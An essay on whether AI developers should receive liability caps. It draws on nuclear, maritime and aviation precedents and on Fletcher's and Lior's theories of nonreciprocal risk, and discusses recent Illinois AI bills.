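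Harm from AI is also harder to trace to its source. The source of Chernobyl's fallout was obvious, but a virus carries no record of which model helped someone design it. Making one company liable helps victims only if they can identify it. They may also need to know which country's courts will hear their case. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the American developer's legal responsibility is unclear. AI has no equivalent of the nuclear conventions to settle such questions.

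The American nuclear fund spreads its cost over 95 reactors. To raise $20 billion, five AI developers would have to pay $4 billion each, perhaps just as governments were suspending models like the one that failed. One advantage of a small group is that an insurer can watch each member closely.

Licensing is the part of the nuclear system that matters most for a liability cap, because a cap weakens operators' incentive to take care and licensing partly makes up for that. American AI developers need no comparable licence, although some pending bills would let the government block a dangerous model. Weil argues that no set of rules short of a ban would be enough for AI anyway, because regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He therefore wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, directly or through insurers.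 If he is right, a cap for AI developers would weaken their incentive to take care, and licensing could not make up for it.

Pooling inspections would be harder for AI than for nuclear power. Engineers inspect a nuclear plant every year or two and find it barely changed, while an AI developer may release several models in that time. Trout points out that an insurer that cannot price a risk precisely can still refuse to cover a company that skips basic precautions. He also suggests that developers lend engineers to their mutual insurer, as utilities lend staff for peer reviews. But when those reviews began, most utilities had local monopolies and little to lose by showing a neighbour how they worked. AI developers are rivals, and an inspector would often need to see the information they most want to hide.

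A reactor also stays where its owner built it, but anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and no insurer can inspect all the copies. If the original developer alone were liable, it would pay for harm caused by strangers' changes. If the law exempted the developer, nobody might be liable for harm caused by the most widely copied models. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its open model to build a weapon, but not if publishing the model merely pushed rivals to move faster and one of them caused a disaster. He therefore accepts that open models may need direct regulation.

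Finally, even a government's ability to pay is limited. A $10 trillion loss is about a third of what the United States produces in a year, or roughly $75,000 per household, and many of the taxpayers would also be victims. The government could borrow some of the money, but a promise to pay it all would not be credible. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Trout recognises that for such risks his fee would really be a tax, meant only to make developers more careful.

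## Whether a cap for AI developers would admit that the risk is nonreciprocal

Suppose AI developers asked Congress for a liability cap like the one in Trout's scheme. A critic might reply that the request gives something away:

1. A cap matters only if losses above it are possible.
2. A firm that needs a cap could not pay for those losses.
3. The losses would therefore fall on other people, who put the firm in no similar danger.
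4. So anyone who asks for a cap, or grants one, acknowledges that the firm imposes a nonreciprocal risk.

The argument describes nuclear power well. Utilities told Congress in 1956 that they could not risk insolvency over a reactor, and the people who would have gone unpaid after an accident lived downwind. But the argument has gaps that matter more for AI, where it is less obvious who endangers whom.

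### Large losses and one-sided risks

A cap matters only if the damage could exceed it, unless a firm fears a mistaken verdict. A firm that could never do $5 billion of damage would still want a $5 billion cap if a jury might award $50 billion for $1 billion of damage.

The claim that the firm could not pay is weaker, because firms also ask for caps they don't need. After the container ship *Dali* brought down Baltimore's Key Bridge in 2024, its owner and manager used a law that lets shipowners limit their liability, and asked a federal court to cap theirs at about $44 million. Their insurance covered claims of up to about $3 billion.

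Even if both claims were true of AI developers, they would show only that the possible losses are very large. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. But a huge risk can still be reciprocal. In Fletcher's textile country, every mill owner has a reservoir that could ruin the mill next door. Even if none of them could afford to pay for a flood and all of them asked for a cap, their risks would still offset each other.

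The argument's only basis for calling the risk nonreciprocal is the claim that the losses would fall on people who put the firm in no similar danger. Whether that claim is true of AI doesn't depend on whether anybody asks for a cap or gets one.

### Ships and airlines

Shipowners had caps long before nuclear operators did. A US law of 1851 lets a shipowner limit its liability to the value of the ship after the accident plus the payment due for the voyage, unless the owner knew of the problem that caused the accident. Many other countries follow treaties that base the limit on the ship's size. Under the current treaty, the limit for deaths and injuries is 3.02 million SDR (about $4 million) for a ship of up to 2,000 tons, according to *Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims* (2016), from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO.

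A cap does not logically imply that a risk is nonreciprocal. If two ships collide, each owner can invoke the liability limit against the other, although each ship endangered the other to about the same degree. Fletcher's example of a reciprocal risk at sea is two sailors who tie their ships to the same buoy in rough weather.

The same limits apply to strangers. The *International Convention Relating to the Limitation of the Liability of Owners* (1957) covered deaths on board and those of other people, "whether on land" or on the water. The *Dali* killed six construction workers, as WTOP News reported in *Judge dismisses Dali owner's lawsuit against shipbuilder over Key Bridge collapse* (2026). They were working on the bridge and posed no danger to the ship. A shipping cap can thus limit claims by a fellow shipowner, a passenger who bought a ticket, or somebody who had nothing to do with the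 voyage.

Airline caps are a different kind of counterexample. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 limited what an airline owed for each passenger killed on an international flight to 125,000 gold francs, which for decades was worth about $8,300. Passengers do not endanger an airline as it endangers them, so this risk is also nonreciprocal on a literal reading of Fletcher's definition. But passengers choose to fly, gain directly from the flight, and can insure their own lives. The case against capping a reactor's liability is stronger because its neighbours did not choose the risk. McMillan distinguished them from airline passengers on this ground.

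The people under the flight path are in the same position as a reactor's neighbours, but the Warsaw cap did not apply to them. Although a 1952 treaty capped liability to people on the ground, the United States never joined it. American airlines therefore had a cap only on claims by their customers, not on claims by strangers, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the critic were right.

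### Is strict liability a better sign?

Fletcher linked nonreciprocal risk to strict liability and never to caps. In the table, the cap applies to both reciprocal and nonreciprocal risks, but strict liability applies only to nonreciprocal ones.

| Accident | Liability capped? | Strict liability? | Do the victims put the injurer in similar danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ship hits another | yes | no | yes |
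| A ship hits a bridge | yes | no | no |
| A tanker's oil reaches a coast (1992 treaty) | yes | yes | no |
| A passenger dies on an international flight (1929 treaty) | yes | no | no, but they chose to fly |
| A plane hits a house (US law when Fletcher wrote) | no | yes | no |
| A reactor contaminates a town (Paris Convention) | usually | yes | no |

Shipping is the most useful comparison because shipowners can harm both each other and people outside the industry. They can limit their liability for both collisions and oil spills. But a shipowner suing over a collision must prove fault, while a fishing village suing over a spill need not. Fletcher listed oil spills among the nonreciprocal risks of modern life.

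The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy avoided the name in 1966, partly because strict liability would have sounded like a warning.

Still, strict liability has other justifications. Shavell's economic case for it applies no matter who bears the risk. *Just Strict Liability* justifies it on the ground that people wrong others when they delegate tasks to things that cannot care about anyone, such as dynamite or AI. Employers also pay injured workers without proof of fault, even though the workers chose to take the job. A legislature could therefore make AI developers strictly liable without accepting Fletcher's theory.

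Trout accepts something close to the claim that the risk is nonreciprocal. He argues that if an AI catastrophe happened, the system would certainly have created a "disproportionate, excessive risk of harm" compared with anything its victims did. He uses this to support strict liability, but he bases his case for the cap on insurability and AI's wider benefits. So even in a scheme that combines the two, nonreciprocity is a reason for the strict liability and not for the cap.

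### A request as evidence

A cap could still be evidence of a nonreciprocal risk without proving one. The strength of that evidence depends on how often industries with other kinds of risk also ask for caps. Suppose 60% of industries with nonreciprocal risks seek caps, and 40% of other industries do too. If the odds that an industry's risk is nonreciprocal were even beforehand, a request for a cap would raise them only to 3 to 2.

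The evidence is better if the developer wants a cap on claims by strangers. A developer can already limit many of its customers' claims through its terms of service, especially when the customers are businesses, but it has no contract with the woman in the blackout. Much of the protection a statutory cap adds is therefore against claims by people like her. The cap would also help when a customer dies, since contract terms often fail to block those claims.

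A developer's request for a cap is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, unless the developer has to pay for the cap. Suppose a developer that can raise $40 billion to pay damages asks for a $10 billion cap. In a large enough catastrophe, the cap would save it $30 billion. If the chance of that were one in a billion each year, the cap would be worth only $30 a year, but the developer might as well accept it if it were free. If the developer offered to pay $30 million a year, that would suggest it put the annual chance at around 1 in 1,000, or somewhat lower if it was willing to pay extra to avoid ruin.

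### Other reasons for a cap

Developers and legislators might want a cap for reasons that have little to do with who endangers whom.

One possible reason for a cap is that insurers don't yet know how to price the risk. Ramakrishnan argues that general-purpose models are unusually hard to insure because people can misuse them in so many ways. He notes that courts have refused to hold makers of non-defective components liable for defects in other firms' products, partly because nobody could insure against every use of a part. If this were the real reason for a cap, the cap should end once the insurance market grows. Airlines' caps largely did end. Under a 1999 treaty, an airline now owes up to about $200,000 per passenger regardless of fault, and must pay any damages above that unless it proves it was not negligent. The nuclear cap was also meant to be temporary, but it did not end as the insurance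 market grew.

A government may also want more of an industry than full liability would allow. Congress passed the 1851 shipping law to help American shipowners compete with British ones. In 1986, Congress shielded vaccine makers from most lawsuits, and Ramakrishnan cites research crediting that law with reviving the vaccine market. He thinks strict liability would suppress useful AI in the same way. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used its model's advice on drug doses to harm themselves, it might train the model to refuse even sensible questions about medicine. A general subsidy would not fix this, because the developer could take the money and still train the model to refuse.

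That is a serious objection to broad strict liability, but a much weaker argument for a catastrophe cap. A developer worried about answers on drug doses faces many moderate claims, all far below $10 billion. The cap would help only with the rare enormous claim, and a public fund could pay the victims of such an accident without increasing the developer's liability.

Unpredictable courts are another possible reason for a cap. In 1975, after doctors' insurance premiums had soared, California capped damages for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases at $250,000. AI developers might reasonably fear what a jury would do without precedents to guide it. But this supports a cap on the damages that are hardest to measure, or one set near the largest plausible loss, rather than one that cancels claims for easily measured losses such as houses and hospital bills.

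The cap might instead be part of a fair exchange, in which victims give up large, uncertain claims for smaller, reliable payments. The 1986 vaccine law set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays injured people without proof of fault. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* sketches a similar federal scheme for some AI injuries, modelled on workers' compensation. It would pay scheduled benefits and override state tort claims for the same harm.

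Of these explanations, the fair exchange most strongly implies that victims have a claim, since a government has no reason to offer them something in return unless they had one to give up. But all of the explanations are consistent with the critic's claim about who would bear the losses. Even if a legislature granted a cap purely to help an industry, losses above the cap might still fall on people who pose no danger to that industry.

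### What would count as an admission

A public admission has to be something that a person or institution states, and a developer that only requests a cap states very little. Under the *Convention on limitation of liability for maritime claims, 1976* (1976), a shipowner who invokes the limit does not thereby admit liability. That clause concerns a particular accident rather than the dangers of shipping, but a legislature could write a similar disclaimer into an AI law. The disclaimer would affect what lawyers could argue in court without changing who was in danger.

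A statute would most clearly admit that the risk is nonreciprocal if it included a finding that frontier AI exposes people to a danger they do nothing to create and do not impose in return. The Future of Life Institute's model bill comes close, since it would declare frontier AI development an "ultra-hazardous activity", but it proposes strict liability, not a cap. Oddly, the declaration would apply only when a model causes catastrophic harm, although the activity is just as dangerous before the accident.

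Illinois's SB 3444, by contrast, would have protected developers from liability without any such declaration. The synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) lists what a developer must publish to qualify, but contains no finding about who would bear the harm. Yet the catastrophes the bill covered included those in which a model helped somebody make a biological weapon, as Munis reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026). Whoever wrote that definition probably believed that such harm is possible and that many of the dead would have no connection to the developer.

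Like the shipping limit, the bill's shield would not have covered intentional or reckless harm. A shipowner loses the limit if it caused the loss intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that the loss would probably result, according to AMT Insurance's *Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims*. But a shipowner that was merely careless still pays up to the limit, whereas the bill would have let a careless developer pay nothing.

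OpenAI's handling of the bill shows that a company may admit little by supporting a law. The company testified in favour of the bill in the spring of 2026. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that in May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the "liability safe harbor", had been silent about it, and had backed the bill for other reasons. Critics may doubt this, but after that statement nobody can fairly cite OpenAI's support as an admission that the risk is one-sided. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which the legislature sent to the governor in June. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law requires safety disclosures from January 2027 and audits from January 2028.

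Developers have said more about the danger when they were not asking for protection. In 2023 leading companies promised the White House that they would test their models for misuse, including help with designing weapons. Altman has said that AI might contribute to disasters so large that only a government could deal with them. The companies and Altman thereby concede that the losses could be very large and could reach people who are not customers. They don't say whether those people endanger the developers in return, perhaps because the answer seems obvious.

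### Lior's case for strict liability

One can argue more directly that AI imposes nonreciprocal risks by looking at what AI systems do. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, has applied Fletcher's theory to AI more fully than anyone else discussed here. *Artificial Intelligence Liability, Nonreciprocal Risks and Network Theory* (Lior 2019) starts from an old objection by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff that judgments about nonreciprocity are subjective. Lior answers with network theory, which represents people and AI systems as points ("nodes") and the connections between them as lines ("edges").

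An AI system can have far more connections than a person, and can act through them faster and more often. Suppose each message sent to a stranger has a 1-in-10-million chance of causing $1,000 of harm. A person who sends 50 messages a day creates an expected loss of half a cent a day. An AI agent that sends a million creates an expected loss of $100, or 20,000 times as much, even if it takes as much care over each message. Lior concludes that such high activity can make the risk nonreciprocal, and that strict liability is the right response because negligence depends mainly on how much care was taken.

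*The AI Accident Network* (Lior, 2021) adds that the structure of the network can help courts identify who should pay, which would be useful when several companies blame each other.

The network measures how much risk a system creates and how far it might spread, which gives courts something more definite than a metaphor. It is less useful for showing whether the risk runs in one direction. One of Lior's examples is high-speed trading software. If two firms run such programs against each other, each firm is very active and endangers the other, so on Fletcher's theory neither could recover from the other without proving fault. A pensioner whose savings disappear when both programs fail is in a different position, because the pensioner posed no comparable risk to the firms. Courts would need to compare the risks in both directions as well as count the connections.

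Lior's argument also combines two theories that can disagree, because Shavell's reason for strict liability is its effect on behaviour and Fletcher's is not.

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) is less insistent on a special rule than Lior's earlier work, and argues that existing tort law is flexible enough for AI. It also points out that nobody can predict exactly how an AI system will depart from its developer's goals, but developers know that this kind of failure is possible and release their products anyway. This helps victims under Fletcher's theory, because developers would struggle to claim the excuse of unavoidable ignorance.

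*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) calls the case for strict liability across all AI harms a "siren song". This objection is strongest for everyday uses, where an AI system may be no more dangerous than the person it replaces. It is weaker against a claim limited to catastrophes. In either case, the strength of Lior's argument does not depend on whether developers ask for a cap.

### If everyone uses AI

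A developer could reply that AI is more like driving than like a reactor. Almost everyone uses AI or benefits from it, so perhaps the risks cancel out.

Benefiting from AI does not make its risks reciprocal, just as using electricity does not make a reactor's risks reciprocal for its neighbours. If the woman in the blackout had used a chatbot to write her restaurant's menu, she would not have endangered the chatbot's developer.

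A better version of the objection is that people who use AI endanger each other. Two companies that deploy agents on the internet may each expose the other to hacking and expensive mistakes. The risk between them may well be reciprocal, as it is between two ordinary drivers. The same is true of rival frontier developers. If one developer's model damaged another's data centre, Fletcher would probably require the second developer to prove negligence, because its own models create a similar danger.

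This doesn't help the developer against everybody else. Fletcher thought motoring as a whole imposes a nonreciprocal risk on pedestrians, even though the risk is reciprocal among drivers. He discussed a California case in which a bystander sued a carmaker over a defective car. Making the carmaker pay would raise the price of cars. He thought this was fair because drivers would then pay for a danger they impose on people outside the car. An AI developer could likewise pay people hurt by its model and recover the cost from its customers.

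Fletcher admitted that it is hard to say how many people must take part in an activity, such as crop dusting, before its risk becomes reciprocal. He asked whether it takes everyone or just half the community. He was tempted to say that the risk is always nonreciprocal for anyone who doesn't take part, but saw that someone would still have to decide what counts as the same activity. For AI, the answer depends almost entirely on that decision, as it does under the Restatement's "common usage" test. Most people take part in "using AI", but only a handful of companies take part in "training and releasing models that could help cause a pandemic".

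The narrower description suits a catastrophe better because it names the activity that creates the danger. Asking a chatbot for recipes does not put anyone at risk of a pandemic. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread soon to many more developers, which could make it harder for courts to call such work uncommon. But even with 500 such developers instead of five, the risk would be reciprocal only among those companies and still one-sided for everyone else.

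The developer's strongest reply is that when a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the terrorist may have imposed the risk and the developer only sold a tool. Ramakrishnan points out that American courts have generally taken this view of gun sellers and have declined to treat selling guns as abnormally dangerous. The reply does not work when an AI agent causes harm without anyone telling it to. Fletcher's theory gives no clear answer for deliberate misuse, and people who agree that the victims face a one-sided risk may still disagree about whether the developer imposed it.

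### What an admission would settle

Refusing developers a cap would not make the risk reciprocal. They have no cap now, and the woman in the blackout still poses no danger to them. Outsiders can bear losses even when no cap applies. The city of Baltimore and about 11 private claimants, including dockworkers and small businesses, sought damages for economic losses from the bridge collapse (Simpson, *Ship Owner Seeks Dismissal of Economic Loss Claims From Baltimore Bridge Collapse*, 2026). A judge rejected most of the economic claims in the case (Simpson, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*, 2026). Those losses stayed with the claimants, whatever limit applied to the remaining claims.

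Admitting that AI imposes a nonreciprocal risk would not show that developing it is wrong. Fletcher accepted that society may often need to distribute risk unequally, so on his theory a dangerous activity may continue if those who carry it out pay for the harm it causes.

Admitting that the risk is nonreciprocal would not make the activity permissible either. Whether anyone should release a particular model depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, what benefits the model offers, and whether there is a safer way to get them. If a developer acknowledged a 1-in-100 chance of killing a million people, its honesty would not give anyone a good reason to accept that risk.

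Admitting that the risk is nonreciprocal would mainly affect the argument over who pays. A legislature could find that AI developers impose a one-sided danger on the public and still cap what they owe, because a cap limits only the developers' share. But on Fletcher's theory, it could not then tell victims that the rest of their losses were part of the ordinary risk of living among other people, so it would have to find somebody else to compensate them.
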